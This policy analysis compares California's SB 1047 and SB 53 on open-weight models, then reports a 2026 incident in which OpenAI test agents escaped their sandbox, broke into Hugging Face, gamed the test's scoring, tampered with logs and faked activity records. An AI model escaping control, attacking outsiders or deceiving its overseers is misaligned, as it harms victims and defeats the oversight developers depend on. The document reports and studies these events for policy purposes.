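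This solved the shutdown problem for open-weight developers, who could comply if they were able to turn off their own machines. It also answered Lofgren's worry that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model if its developer "could pull the plug at any time". But it meant a shutdown would do little to stop misuse of an open model.

The amendment did not settle who was liable for modified copies. The duty of reasonable care and the ban on risky releases applied to derivatives, including those the developer did not control. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported that Wiener had promised open-source developers would not be liable for models that others had substantially fine-tuned. But the final bill set a very high threshold, shifting responsibility to the person doing the fine-tuning only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations,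 at a cost of more than $10 million.

The Assembly committee's staff doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety against all the fine-tuning below that limit. OpenAI said that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the staff estimated at 200,000 tokens. According to leaked figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, or 65 million times as many. The committee's solution was to let the state adjust the limit from 2027.

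The final wording also left it unclear whether a developer would be responsible for cheap modifications to its model. Read literally, it counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, which would exclude nearly all such copies. But the developer's tests of the original model still had to cover the risks of later modification, so a court might have held the developer responsible for a cheap change it should have foreseen.

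The bill limited developers' liability for misuse. A court could compare a developer's precautions with those of its competitors, and the bill excluded harms from information that ordinary people could find elsewhere. Meta could have released a very large Llama model if it had good evidence that even modified copies posed no unreasonable risk. But in 2024 there was no agreed way to produce such evidence. Lofgren complained that the necessary standard tests did not exist, and OpenAI did not publish its study of malicious fine-tuning until a year later. Understanding AI predicted that company lawyers, facing an unclear law and possible penalties of millions of dollars, would advise against releasing the weights.

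### What Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face wanted

On 8 August 2024, after the June amendments but before the final ones, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener. They supported the goal of responsible AI development and applauded CalCompute. They neither opposed nor endorsed the bill's disclosure duties, and their letter does not mention audits, incident reports, the publication of safety protocols or the shutdown duty. It discusses transparency only as a benefit of open models, which researchers and regulators "can more easily test and assess".

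The three organisations objected mainly to making developers vouch for what other people did. At the time, the bill required "reasonable assurance" that a model and its derivatives would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it clarified only that the phrase did not mean certainty. The organisations compared this to asking the maker of a word processor for an assurance that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. They wanted the law to divide responsibility among everyone who develops or uses a model, according to what each can technically do.

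Neither the developer of a word processor nor the developer of an AI model can see what people do with a downloaded copy, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But a word processor gives a kidnapper very little help, while SB 1047 was about models that might make mass killing substantially easier. A model's developer can test for that before release.

The organisations also objected to a proposed state office, the Frontier Model Division, which could decide from 2027 which models the bill covered. They feared that as computing became cheaper, start-ups and universities would soon cross the threshold. Start-ups and universities already had some protection, because only the legislature could change the $100 million minimum.

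They also asked for a broader definition of open-source AI that would include models released with legal or technical restrictions, and suggested that Wiener work with a body such as the Open Source Initiative. Two months later the Initiative published its own definition, which excludes models whose licences restrict how people may use them.

The legislature accepted several of these points. It replaced "reasonable assurance" with a duty of "reasonable care" and removed the definition of open-source AI. It also dropped the Frontier Model Division. Wiener told Lawfare that Anthropic had proposed that change. In the division's place, an existing state agency would update the thresholds every year with advice from the open-source community and others, and the new board would have to approve each update.

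Mozilla welcomed many of the amendments but still asked Newsom to consider "the serious harm this bill may do to the open source ecosystem". Its main remaining example was that the board would oversee the thresholds without having to update them as AI proved safe. This was only partly right, because the bill did require yearly updates so that the thresholds applied to models posing "significant risk", though it did not explicitly tell the state to relax them.

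Andreessen Horowitz was much more hostile to disclosure than the three open-source organisations. At the time, the bill would have required developers to describe their models' risks to the state under penalty of perjury. The firm predicted that lawyers would tell developers to list every conceivable danger, making the statements less informative. It also warned that competitors could obtain confidential reports through public records requests. The final bill dropped the perjury penalty and exempted safety protocols and audit reports from such requests.

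### Whether open release makes models safer

The AI Alliance also argued that open source has historically been "a more secure approach to technology development", because anyone with the weights can look for vulnerabilities, and what they find helps secure closed models too. The R Street letter adds that researchers have relied on open models for much of their safety work. Outsiders' work on DeepSeek-R1 later supported the claim that open weights help people find vulnerabilities, but it did not solve the problem of copies already in circulation.

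If legislators kept the bill's structure, the Alliance wanted them to limit developers' obligations to situations developers control. This seems fair, since nobody should have to do the impossible, but it would also let a company end its obligations for a model by giving the model away, which is when supporters of the bill thought the danger became permanent.

Those supporters agreed that nobody can recall published weights, and concluded that the safety check must come before release. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2024), who described himself as a lifelong supporter of open source, made this argument in Fortune. His example was an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child sexual abuse images. The developer's terms prohibited this, but, he wrote, "now the model is released and we can never go back". SB 1047 was not designed to prevent that crime, since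 its critical harms included only mass casualties and other disasters on that scale. But Bengio thought the example showed why the state could not wait to act until much more capable models were openly released.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, told Understanding AI that if the bill stopped such releases, "that's a sign that they should have been stopped". *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and noted that it did not create a licensing regime.

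The disagreement depends largely on how dangerous people expect the models to be. Understanding AI compares open models to trucks, which nobody would ban just because people can turn them into bombs. A model that helps hackers may help defenders even more, and it was unclear whether SB 1047 would let a developer count that benefit in its favour. The comparison works reasonably well for cyberattacks but is much less convincing for a pathogen that could start a pandemic, because a single misuse might outweigh all the benefits of releasing the model.

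Lofgren thought the evidence did not yet justify restrictions. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, had advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not to restrict them yet.

### Newsom's veto

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

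In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not people used the system for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted regulation to be based on empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

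Newsom's veto message does not mention open source, model weights or liability for modified copies. It refers to the risk of "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement", but does not connect this to open release. Mozilla and others had raised the open-source objection with Newsom directly, so it may still have influenced him.

Newsom's main reason for the veto was awkward for open-source groups, because a law that covered smaller, specialised models could affect many open developers who would never spend $100 million on training. It might apply, for example, to a model like Evo 2, the open DNA model that researchers later fine-tuned on human viruses.

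Newsom did not object to the bill's disclosure duties, and he agreed with Wiener that "safety protocols must be adopted". In 2025, Wiener's SB 53 brought back the duty to publish these protocols but left out the ban on risky releases.

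## SB 53: California's law on disclosure by frontier developers

SB 53 requires the richest frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to follow what they publish. It doesn't require any developer to keep control of a model.

### From the working group to the governor's signature

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led the group, which published the California Report on 17 June 2025. The report took no position on any particular bill. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which the state lets companies choose how to manage the risks of their models but requires them to disclose enough for others to check.

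They also warned that a company can disclose only what it knows. Outside evaluators can find what the company missed because there are far more of them, their backgrounds are more varied, and they have no commercial ties to the company.

Senator Scott Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025. The Senate passed it on 28 May (FastDemocracy bill tracker, *Artificial intelligence models*, 2025), with no votes against. At that point the bill dealt only with whistleblowers and CalCompute, the public computing cluster that had also been part of SB 1047. Wiener added the disclosure duties three weeks after the California Report came out. He called them a "first-in-the-nation transparency requirement" for the largest AI companies in a press release of 9 July, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

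An Assembly committee made the bill stricter on 16 July 2025, but amendments on 5 September made it much weaker. The Assembly passed it a week later. Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

### Who the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, counting any fine-tuning by the developer. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the bill's duties fall on large developers.

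The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection named DeepSeek-R1 as an example of a frontier model, but the law probably wouldn't cover it. A common way to estimate training computation is to multiply the number of tokens by the number of weights the model uses for each token, then by six. DeepSeek trained R1's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion weights for each. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold.

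Bommasani and colleagues had advised against thresholds based on company size. They wrote that small companies can build influential and risky models, while a revenue test might cover big firms in other industries that are only trying out AI. They thought a computing threshold would work best as an easy first filter to identify developers who deserve a closer look. SB 53 instead uses computing and revenue together to determine each developer's duties.

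The law also covers only a narrow set of dangers. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by escaping the control of its developer or user, or by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight.

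Because of that last condition, a criminal gang that downloaded an open-weight model but directed each step of a cyberattack itself would seem to fall outside the final definition. The July version of the bill covered any model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". Google's framework is also broader than the final law on this point, since the alert threshold that Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed was for helping people with cyberattacks.

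### What developers must publish

A large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", the law's name for a safety framework. The company has to describe how it decides whether a model is dangerously capable, what it does to reduce the danger, and how it uses outside testers. It also has to describe how it weighs the test results before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. The framework also covers security, incidents and internal governance.

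SB 53 sets no minimum standard for any of this. A company with a poor method of testing for biological risks can comply by describing that method. Independent graders gave the safety frameworks they scored in 2025 a median of 18 per cent, and that weakness alone would not break the law.

But the company must follow its framework, so promises that used to be voluntary are now enforceable. Nobody could fine Google under its Seoul commitments for being slow to report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, a company can now reduce its legal risk by promising less. It must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so outsiders can see when it weakens a promise.

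Vague promises are another problem. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, it is still legally unclear what counts as violating a framework. It would be hard to show that a company had broken a promise to "consider" outside testing.

Every frontier developer, large or not, must also publish a transparency report no later than the day it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The basic report gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

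Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and anything else they did to follow their framework. They can put these in a system card. The law requires only summaries, so a reader may learn that a model stayed below the company's limit for biological risk but not which questions the testers asked.

A delay like Google's with Gemini 2.5 Pro would now probably be illegal, if the model was above the computing threshold. SB 53 exempts access that is mainly for developing or evaluating a model, but it would be hard to argue that this exemption covers a model anyone could use.

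Developers may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they redacted and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not explicitly let the attorney general ask for the full version.

### Confidential reports, whistleblowers and penalties

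Only the state sees what companies report about models they use internally. Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The developer can follow another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. The office must restrict the summaries to staff who need them, and nobody can obtain them through a public records request.

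Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents to the same office, and these reports are also confidential. From 2027, the office will send the legislature and the governor a yearly report on these incidents, without naming the companies.

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the law, sets out the whistleblower rules in full. They protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may go to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company with evidence of a violation, or of a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The rules don't cover disclosures to the press. If an employee sues for retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have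 acted the same way without the disclosure.

Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, send each person who makes a report monthly updates on the investigation, and brief their directors every quarter.

Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who was eligible for the law's whistleblower protections. An engineer outside the safety team can still use California's general whistleblower law to report a violation of SB 53. But that law mostly protects people who report illegal conduct, and a company can do something dangerous without breaking any rule. Bommasani and colleagues had pointed to this gap, and SB 53 closes it only for staff who work on safety.

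The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is. Violations include failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, breaking the company's own framework and making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable at the time. For a company that barely qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

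### What changed between July and September 2025

The July version of the bill was much tougher. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) printed it in its analysis for the 16 July hearing, including that day's amendments.

| Subject | Bill after the July amendments | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Risks from internal use | Company publishes its assessments | Company sends the state confidential summaries |
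| Highest penalty | $10 million, for repeated violations that were knowing and dangerous | $1 million per violation |
| Penalty for an accidental, harmless delay in publishing | Up to $10,000, with 30 days to correct a first violation | Up to $1 million, with no grace period |
| Outside testers | Company publishes how much access they had, whether they were independent and what it stopped them from disclosing | Company summarises how far they were involved |
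| Decision to release a model | Company publishes its reasoning and the limits of its tests | Framework describes the general process |
| Repeating the tests | Company states how far outsiders could reproduce them | No equivalent |
| Revenue threshold | $100 million for any of the disclosure duties | $500 million for the fuller duties only |
| Changes to who is covered | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature |
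| Protected whistleblowers | Employees, and contractors and advisers who work on catastrophic risk | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |

The committee's staff wrote in September that the changes were meant to address opponents' concerns. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

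Dropping the audits probably mattered most. In July, the committee's staff had compared a law without them to letting students grade their own exams. They delayed the requirement until 2030 because there were too few qualified auditors. An auditor would have seen the company's internal records, checked whether it had followed its safety protocol, and listed any parts of the protocol that were too vague to check. That list would have helped an attorney general decide whether a company had broken its own rules. Without audits, the state depends largely on what companies and their employees choose to tell it.

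The legislature cut the maximum penalty for the worst offences by 90% but raised it a hundredfold for the mildest ones. Business groups complained that a company might have to pay $1 million for a paperwork error. A court is unlikely to impose the maximum for a harmless delay, because the law bases the penalty on the severity of the offence.

The amendments also removed requirements to disclose details that would have helped outsiders judge a company's tests. Safety advocates had wanted to know how long evaluators had with a model and why the company decided to release it. Open-source advocates value reproducible results, so they might have welcomed the removed requirement to say whether others could repeat the tests.

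### How the law accommodates open release

A developer can meet every requirement of SB 53 after giving up control of a model. The law doesn't require the developer to be able to shut the model down, and it doesn't let the state forbid publishing the weights. The only ban on release is one that a developer writes into its own framework. If the framework rules out releasing models above a certain level of danger, publishing the weights of such a model would break the law.

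The committee considered asking companies to disclose whether they could promptly shut down the copies of their models that they owned and controlled, which would have excluded downloaded copies. The final law does not mention shutdown.

The security provisions also allow open release. A framework must describe how the company protects "unreleased model weights" from theft and tampering. The requirement stops applying to a model's weights once the company publishes them, but it still covers any weights the company has not released.

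Publishing a model's weights counts as deploying it under the law, which defines "deploy" as making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". An open release therefore requires a transparency report, just as the launch of a chatbot does. Sharing the weights with a few testers beforehand does not require one, so a developer could have outsiders evaluate a model privately, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3, and publish its report when it releases the weights to everyone.

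But the deadline is less useful for open models than for closed ones, because alarming test results published alongside the weights come too late to affect the release.

SB 53 also lets a developer disregard the risk from information that is already public in much the same form, but only if the source is something other than a foundation model, such as a biology textbook. Another company's open-weight model would not qualify. When OpenAI assessed gpt-oss, it justified release partly by arguing that existing open models were about as capable in biology. A company can still make that argument in its framework, but can't use it to exclude the risk from the law's definition.

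Open-source groups had feared in 2024 that a state agency would extend SB 1047 to start-ups and universities. Under SB 53, only the legislature can change who is covered. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and consider the views of academics, industry, government and "the open-source community". Open-source developers have no vote on changes under SB 53, whereas SB 1047 would have given them a seat on the board that approved changes.

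CalCompute is the part of the law closest to what open-source advocates want, because it is meant to widen access to computing. The law sets up a 14-member group to plan a publicly owned computing cluster, preferably at the University of California, with staff to run it and help people use it. The group must recommend who should be allowed to use the cluster and report by 1 January 2027. Four members come from universities and national laboratories, three from labour organisations and three from public-interest groups, and four are technical experts. No seat is reserved for open-source developers. The law provides no money for CalCompute, and the group can't start planning until the legislature funds it.

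### What open-source advocates did not get

SB 53 does not require any developer to release weights, code or training data. It doesn't require a description of the data either; a separate California law, AB 2013, covers that. A company could comply fully with SB 53 and still score zero out of 17 for training data in the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

The law also does not give outside researchers access to closed models or the legal protection that Bommasani and colleagues had recommended for them. The September amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower rules, and the committee's staff pointed out that this left hired testers and auditors unprotected. An outsider who finds something alarming in a closed model may therefore have less protection than an employee who does.

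The law is about catastrophic risk, and these omissions are deliberate. If the bill had required developers to publish weights, safety advocates would have opposed it and companies with closed models would have fought it much harder.

### The duties of three developers

Three developers serve as examples here. The first is a large company that keeps its models closed, as Anthropic does. The second is equally large but publishes its weights, as Meta did with Llama 4. The third is a start-up that has trained an open-weight model above the law's training-compute threshold but earns only $50 million a year. It would need substantial outside investment, since the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, put the cost of training at this scale at hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

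| Duty under SB 53 | Large, closed | Large, open weights | Small, open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | None |
| Basic facts about each new frontier model | Publish | Publish | Publish |
| Summaries of risk assessments, results and outside testing | Publish | Publish | None |
| Risks from internal use | Confidential summary to the state | Confidential summary to the state | None |
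| Critical safety incidents | Report to the state | Report to the state | Report to the state |
| Weights, code and training data | No duty to publish | No duty to publish | No duty to publish |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation | None specified |

The two large companies have the same duties. Publishing the weights doesn't exempt a company from any of them or create extra work, but it makes the company's report easier for outsiders to check.

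SB 53 doesn't explicitly require the open-weight company to test what happens when somebody modifies its model. The law may imply this, since the company must describe how it assesses foreseeable risks from deployment, and people will predictably fine-tune a model they can download. But the company chooses its own method. If it promises in its framework to test maliciously fine-tuned copies, it has to keep that promise. OpenAI ran this kind of test voluntarily for gpt-oss.

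The start-up could meet its publishing duties with a few lines on the page where people download the model. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to address the subject. It could release a very powerful model much as DeepSeek released R1, with open weights and no tests of dangerous capabilities. Even if it ignored its duties, SB 53 would impose no fine, because the penalty clause covers only large developers. The legislature acknowledged in the law's opening findings that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks, and that it might then need to pass another law.

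Two details limit this gap. A small laboratory that belongs to a high-revenue company counts as large, because the law adds up the revenue of all affiliates. A start-up whose revenue exceeds $500 million takes on the full duties the following year.

SB 53 requires a transparency report only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so even a large company can release a smaller model, open or closed, without one.

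### Positions at the September hearing

The bill's registered supporters included safety organisations such as the Future of Life Institute, Redwood Research and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, along with labour unions and children's groups. The University of California, which might host CalCompute, also supported it. Anthropic was the only frontier developer registered as a supporter or opponent. It told the committee that the bill relied on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, and would legally require what several companies already did.

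In a letter for the July hearing, the Secure AI Project and its allies had also called the requirements minimal compared with what developers already did voluntarily. They said some parts of the safety protocol were modelled on the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the bill unless it was amended. They objected that small developers would escape the fuller duties even though their models could be just as dangerous, and cited DeepSeek as an example. The objection is reasonable in principle, and Bommasani and colleagues had made the same point. But DeepSeek is a poor example, because its R1 model seems to have fallen far below the computing threshold, so removing the revenue test would not have brought it within the law. On this issue, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face had wanted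 the opposite in 2024, when they worried that safety rules would reach start-ups.

The trade groups' other main objection was about open models. Developers routinely adapt models that others trained, and the groups wanted the bill to say that the original developer's duties end when an unaffiliated party substantially modifies the model. In July they had argued that a developer could not report incidents involving systems it did not control.

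The legislature did not add the sentence they asked for, but the final wording partly meets the objection. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model itself, but not when someone else releases a modified copy. The deadline for reporting an incident runs from the day the developer discovers it, so the law doesn't require the developer to monitor every download. Someone who fine-tunes an open model probably doesn't become a frontier developer unless they use more than 10^26 operations of their own. This is less certain, because the law counts the original training run towards a model's total and does not explicitly say whose computing the total includes.

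Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI were not on the committee's lists in July or September, and neither were the AI Alliance and Andreessen Horowitz, which had also fought SB 1047. Their absence doesn't prove they were satisfied, since the committee's staff cautioned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest amendments. Still, SB 53 left out the liability for modified copies that had most worried open-source groups a year earlier, and the objections on behalf of open models in 2025 came from general business associations. OpenAI, Google and Meta did not register positions in their own names.

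### The first year

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published through the Carnegie Endowment on 10 November, is the fullest assessment so far. It was written by people who helped to shape the policy, and who know the law well but have reasons to want it to succeed. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, also co-wrote the California Report, and another author, Cuéllar, co-led the working group. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, and a third author now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' confidential reports.

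They call SB 53 "a critical first step" and judge it mainly as a way to gather evidence for later laws. By their account, AI developed so quickly in the law's first year that some hypothetical risks became real. For example, models found and exploited unknown software flaws and broke into outside databases. California still has to settle basic questions, such as which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort through incident reports.

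Ziosi and colleagues want the state to strengthen independent evaluation, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that can fully automate AI research. The first recommendation concerns the weakness the legislature created when it removed the audits. The possibility of automated research makes the reports on internal use more important, since a company could automate its research with a model it never releases.

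The public can't yet judge how well the reporting system works, because the state's first summary of incidents isn't due until 2027. Companies' published reports are somewhat better evidence. Google's reports have become much more detailed since the Gemini 2.5 Pro episode, but they had already improved by November 2025, before SB 53 took effect. Public criticism and European law may have contributed as much as SB 53 did.

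The law's clearest failure came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack and that Wiener called the omission a mistake. On 18 November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight. Mandatory standards would go well beyond SB 53, which leaves each company to set its own.

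### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A developer can provide all of these whether or not it publishes its weights, so this kind of law does not by itself hinder open release.

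New York's RAISE Act began as a tougher bill. The version the legislature passed in 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the California committee's staff. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes its text as nearly identical to SB 53's, with a maximum fine of $3 million for repeat violations. Where New York has copied California's wording, publishing weights should also count as deployment and require the same disclosures as releasing a closed model.

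A federal law could still override all three. President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* notes that overriding them would generally take an act of Congress. SB 53 already lets companies follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of California's if the Office of Emergency Services decides that the federal one is at least as strict.

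## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and the reporting of incidents

In July 2026, six months after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI was testing AI agents for hacking ability when they escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the main host of open models. Nobody had told them to attack another company. California's emergency office later said the law did not require OpenAI to report the attack, so most of what the public knows comes from statements by the two companies and from investigators to whom OpenAI gave access.

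### Who disclosed what, and when

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, describes an intrusion by an autonomous AI system that the company could not identify. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible.

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they made public |
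|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An AI agent had reached some of its internal datasets and credentials |
| 21 July | OpenAI | The agents ran on its own models, one of them unreleased, during an internal test |
| 28 July | Hugging Face and OpenAI | A long report from the victim and a short update from OpenAI |
| 29 July | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, would assess the models' behaviour |
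| Early August | OpenAI | A timeline of the attack, at the Black Hat security conference |
| 10 August | California's Office of Emergency Services | The attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53 |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research | About 1,200 agents had used a shared message board, and about 700 had joined the attack |
| 16 November | California's attorney general | The state was suing OpenAI |

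Hugging Face knew which datasets and credentials the intruder had reached, and it had found no sign of tampering with the public models on its site. But it did not know whether the agents ran on a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or on an open-weight model with no restrictions. Only OpenAI could explain that they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research prototype, and that it had reduced the models' refusals for the test.

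OpenAI was also the only company that could warn some of the other victims. In its update of 28 July, it said that its models had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services during the same incident, and had entered a few more accounts in other tests. The owners of those accounts might never have found out on their own.

Hugging Face, the victim of the break-in, at first disclosed more than OpenAI did. Fortune (2026) contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page report with OpenAI's update of seven bullet points. OpenAI later gave the Black Hat presentation and published a technical report that included a plan to centralise its handling of incidents. The programmer Willison (2026) welcomed the presentation on his blog for finally providing a timeline.

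It is still unclear when OpenAI found out. OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally, but ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* cites Reuters' sources as saying that OpenAI knew nothing until it saw Hugging Face's post. Both could be true if OpenAI's staff read the post and then searched their own records. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May.

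The outside investigators corrected OpenAI's first account of why the models broke into Hugging Face. In July, OpenAI wrote that the models had done so to get the answers to the test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents did so mainly to learn how the test was scored. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) explains that the agents found a way to cheat within four hours and then spent days trying to get the scoring software to accept it.

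The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, all of which came after the first warning signs in May. Mission Local reports that the investigators agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how serious its security failures were, or how well it had responded. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. That is reassuring about their findings on the agents' behaviour, but the best independent account still does not cover what OpenAI knew before the attack or whether it should have warned anyone sooner.

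### What Hugging Face concluded about openness

Hugging Face used AI to work out what the agents had done. Its staff first tried leading closed models, but the providers' safety filters blocked their requests, which contained real attack commands. The filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, Z.AI's open-weight model, on their own machines, which also meant they did not have to send the attacker's data, or the credentials it mentioned, to another company.

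Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own systems before an attack. It added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". OpenAI responded by adding Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders more access to its models' hacking abilities. That may solve the problem of refusals, but defenders would still need OpenAI's approval and have to send it sensitive data.

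Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wrote in a comment that OpenAI published with its own statement that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". He argued that it would take open collaboration and broad access to AI for every defender. The incident supports both points. An open-weight model helped Hugging Face understand what had happened on its own servers, but the company needed OpenAI to come forward to learn who had done it.

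Publishing the weights of OpenAI's models would not have revealed the attack, because weights contain no record of what a model has done while running. The evidence was in the two companies' logs. Someone with the weights could have tested whether the models tended to break out, but would not have known that they already had. OpenAI says it never intended to release the prototype, so even a company that published the weights of all its products would probably have kept this model private.

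If the agents had been running on a downloaded open-weight model, Hugging Face might never have identified the attacker. The model's developer would have had no logs, and whoever was running the agents might have had good reason not to report the incident. Developers' reports are therefore most useful for incidents on their own systems. When outsiders misuse open models, the public depends more on reports from victims and the companies that host the models.

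People who use open models also need those reports for their own protection. They download files from Hugging Face and run them on their own machines, so an intruder who altered a popular model there could harm many of them. Hugging Face told its users that it had found no such tampering, and advised them to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity. Users could not have learned this by inspecting the weights of OpenAI's models.

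### Did SB 53 require a report?

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

| Kind of incident | Further conditions | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them | Death or bodily injury results | No known injury |
| A catastrophic risk causes actual harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | Nothing close to this |
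| A developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury results | Arguably a loss of control, but no known injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring | This happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

Loss of control is the most natural description of what happened, but the injury requirement rules it out, which leaves deception. Arnold and Llerena, who work on AI law, doubted in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that the attack met all the conditions for deception. They were writing in July, before most of the details were public.

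They could not tell at the time whether the agents had tried to hide their actions or had simply used every available means to pass the test. The evidence of deception is now much stronger. Greenblatt writes that the agents tried to trick the scoring software and tamper with logs, and Mission Local reports that the agents faked parts of their own activity records. But the investigators published their findings 16 days after the state's emergency office said the attack fell below the threshold.

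The exclusion for evaluations is open to interpretation. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* interprets it as covering the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read it more narrowly, and the wording favours their reading. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking ability, not to find out whether its models would deceive the company or attack outsiders. The exclusion also applies only to deception, not to the other three kinds of incident.

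Arnold and Llerena thought it would be hardest to show that the attack demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". The attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage, far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion. But an attack that does little damage can still be evidence that a much worse one has become more likely. OpenAI's agents escaped its control and carried out a cyberattack without human oversight, and SB 53 lists both among the sources of catastrophic risk. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and wrote that it implied the hacking abilities seen in tests also worked in the real world.

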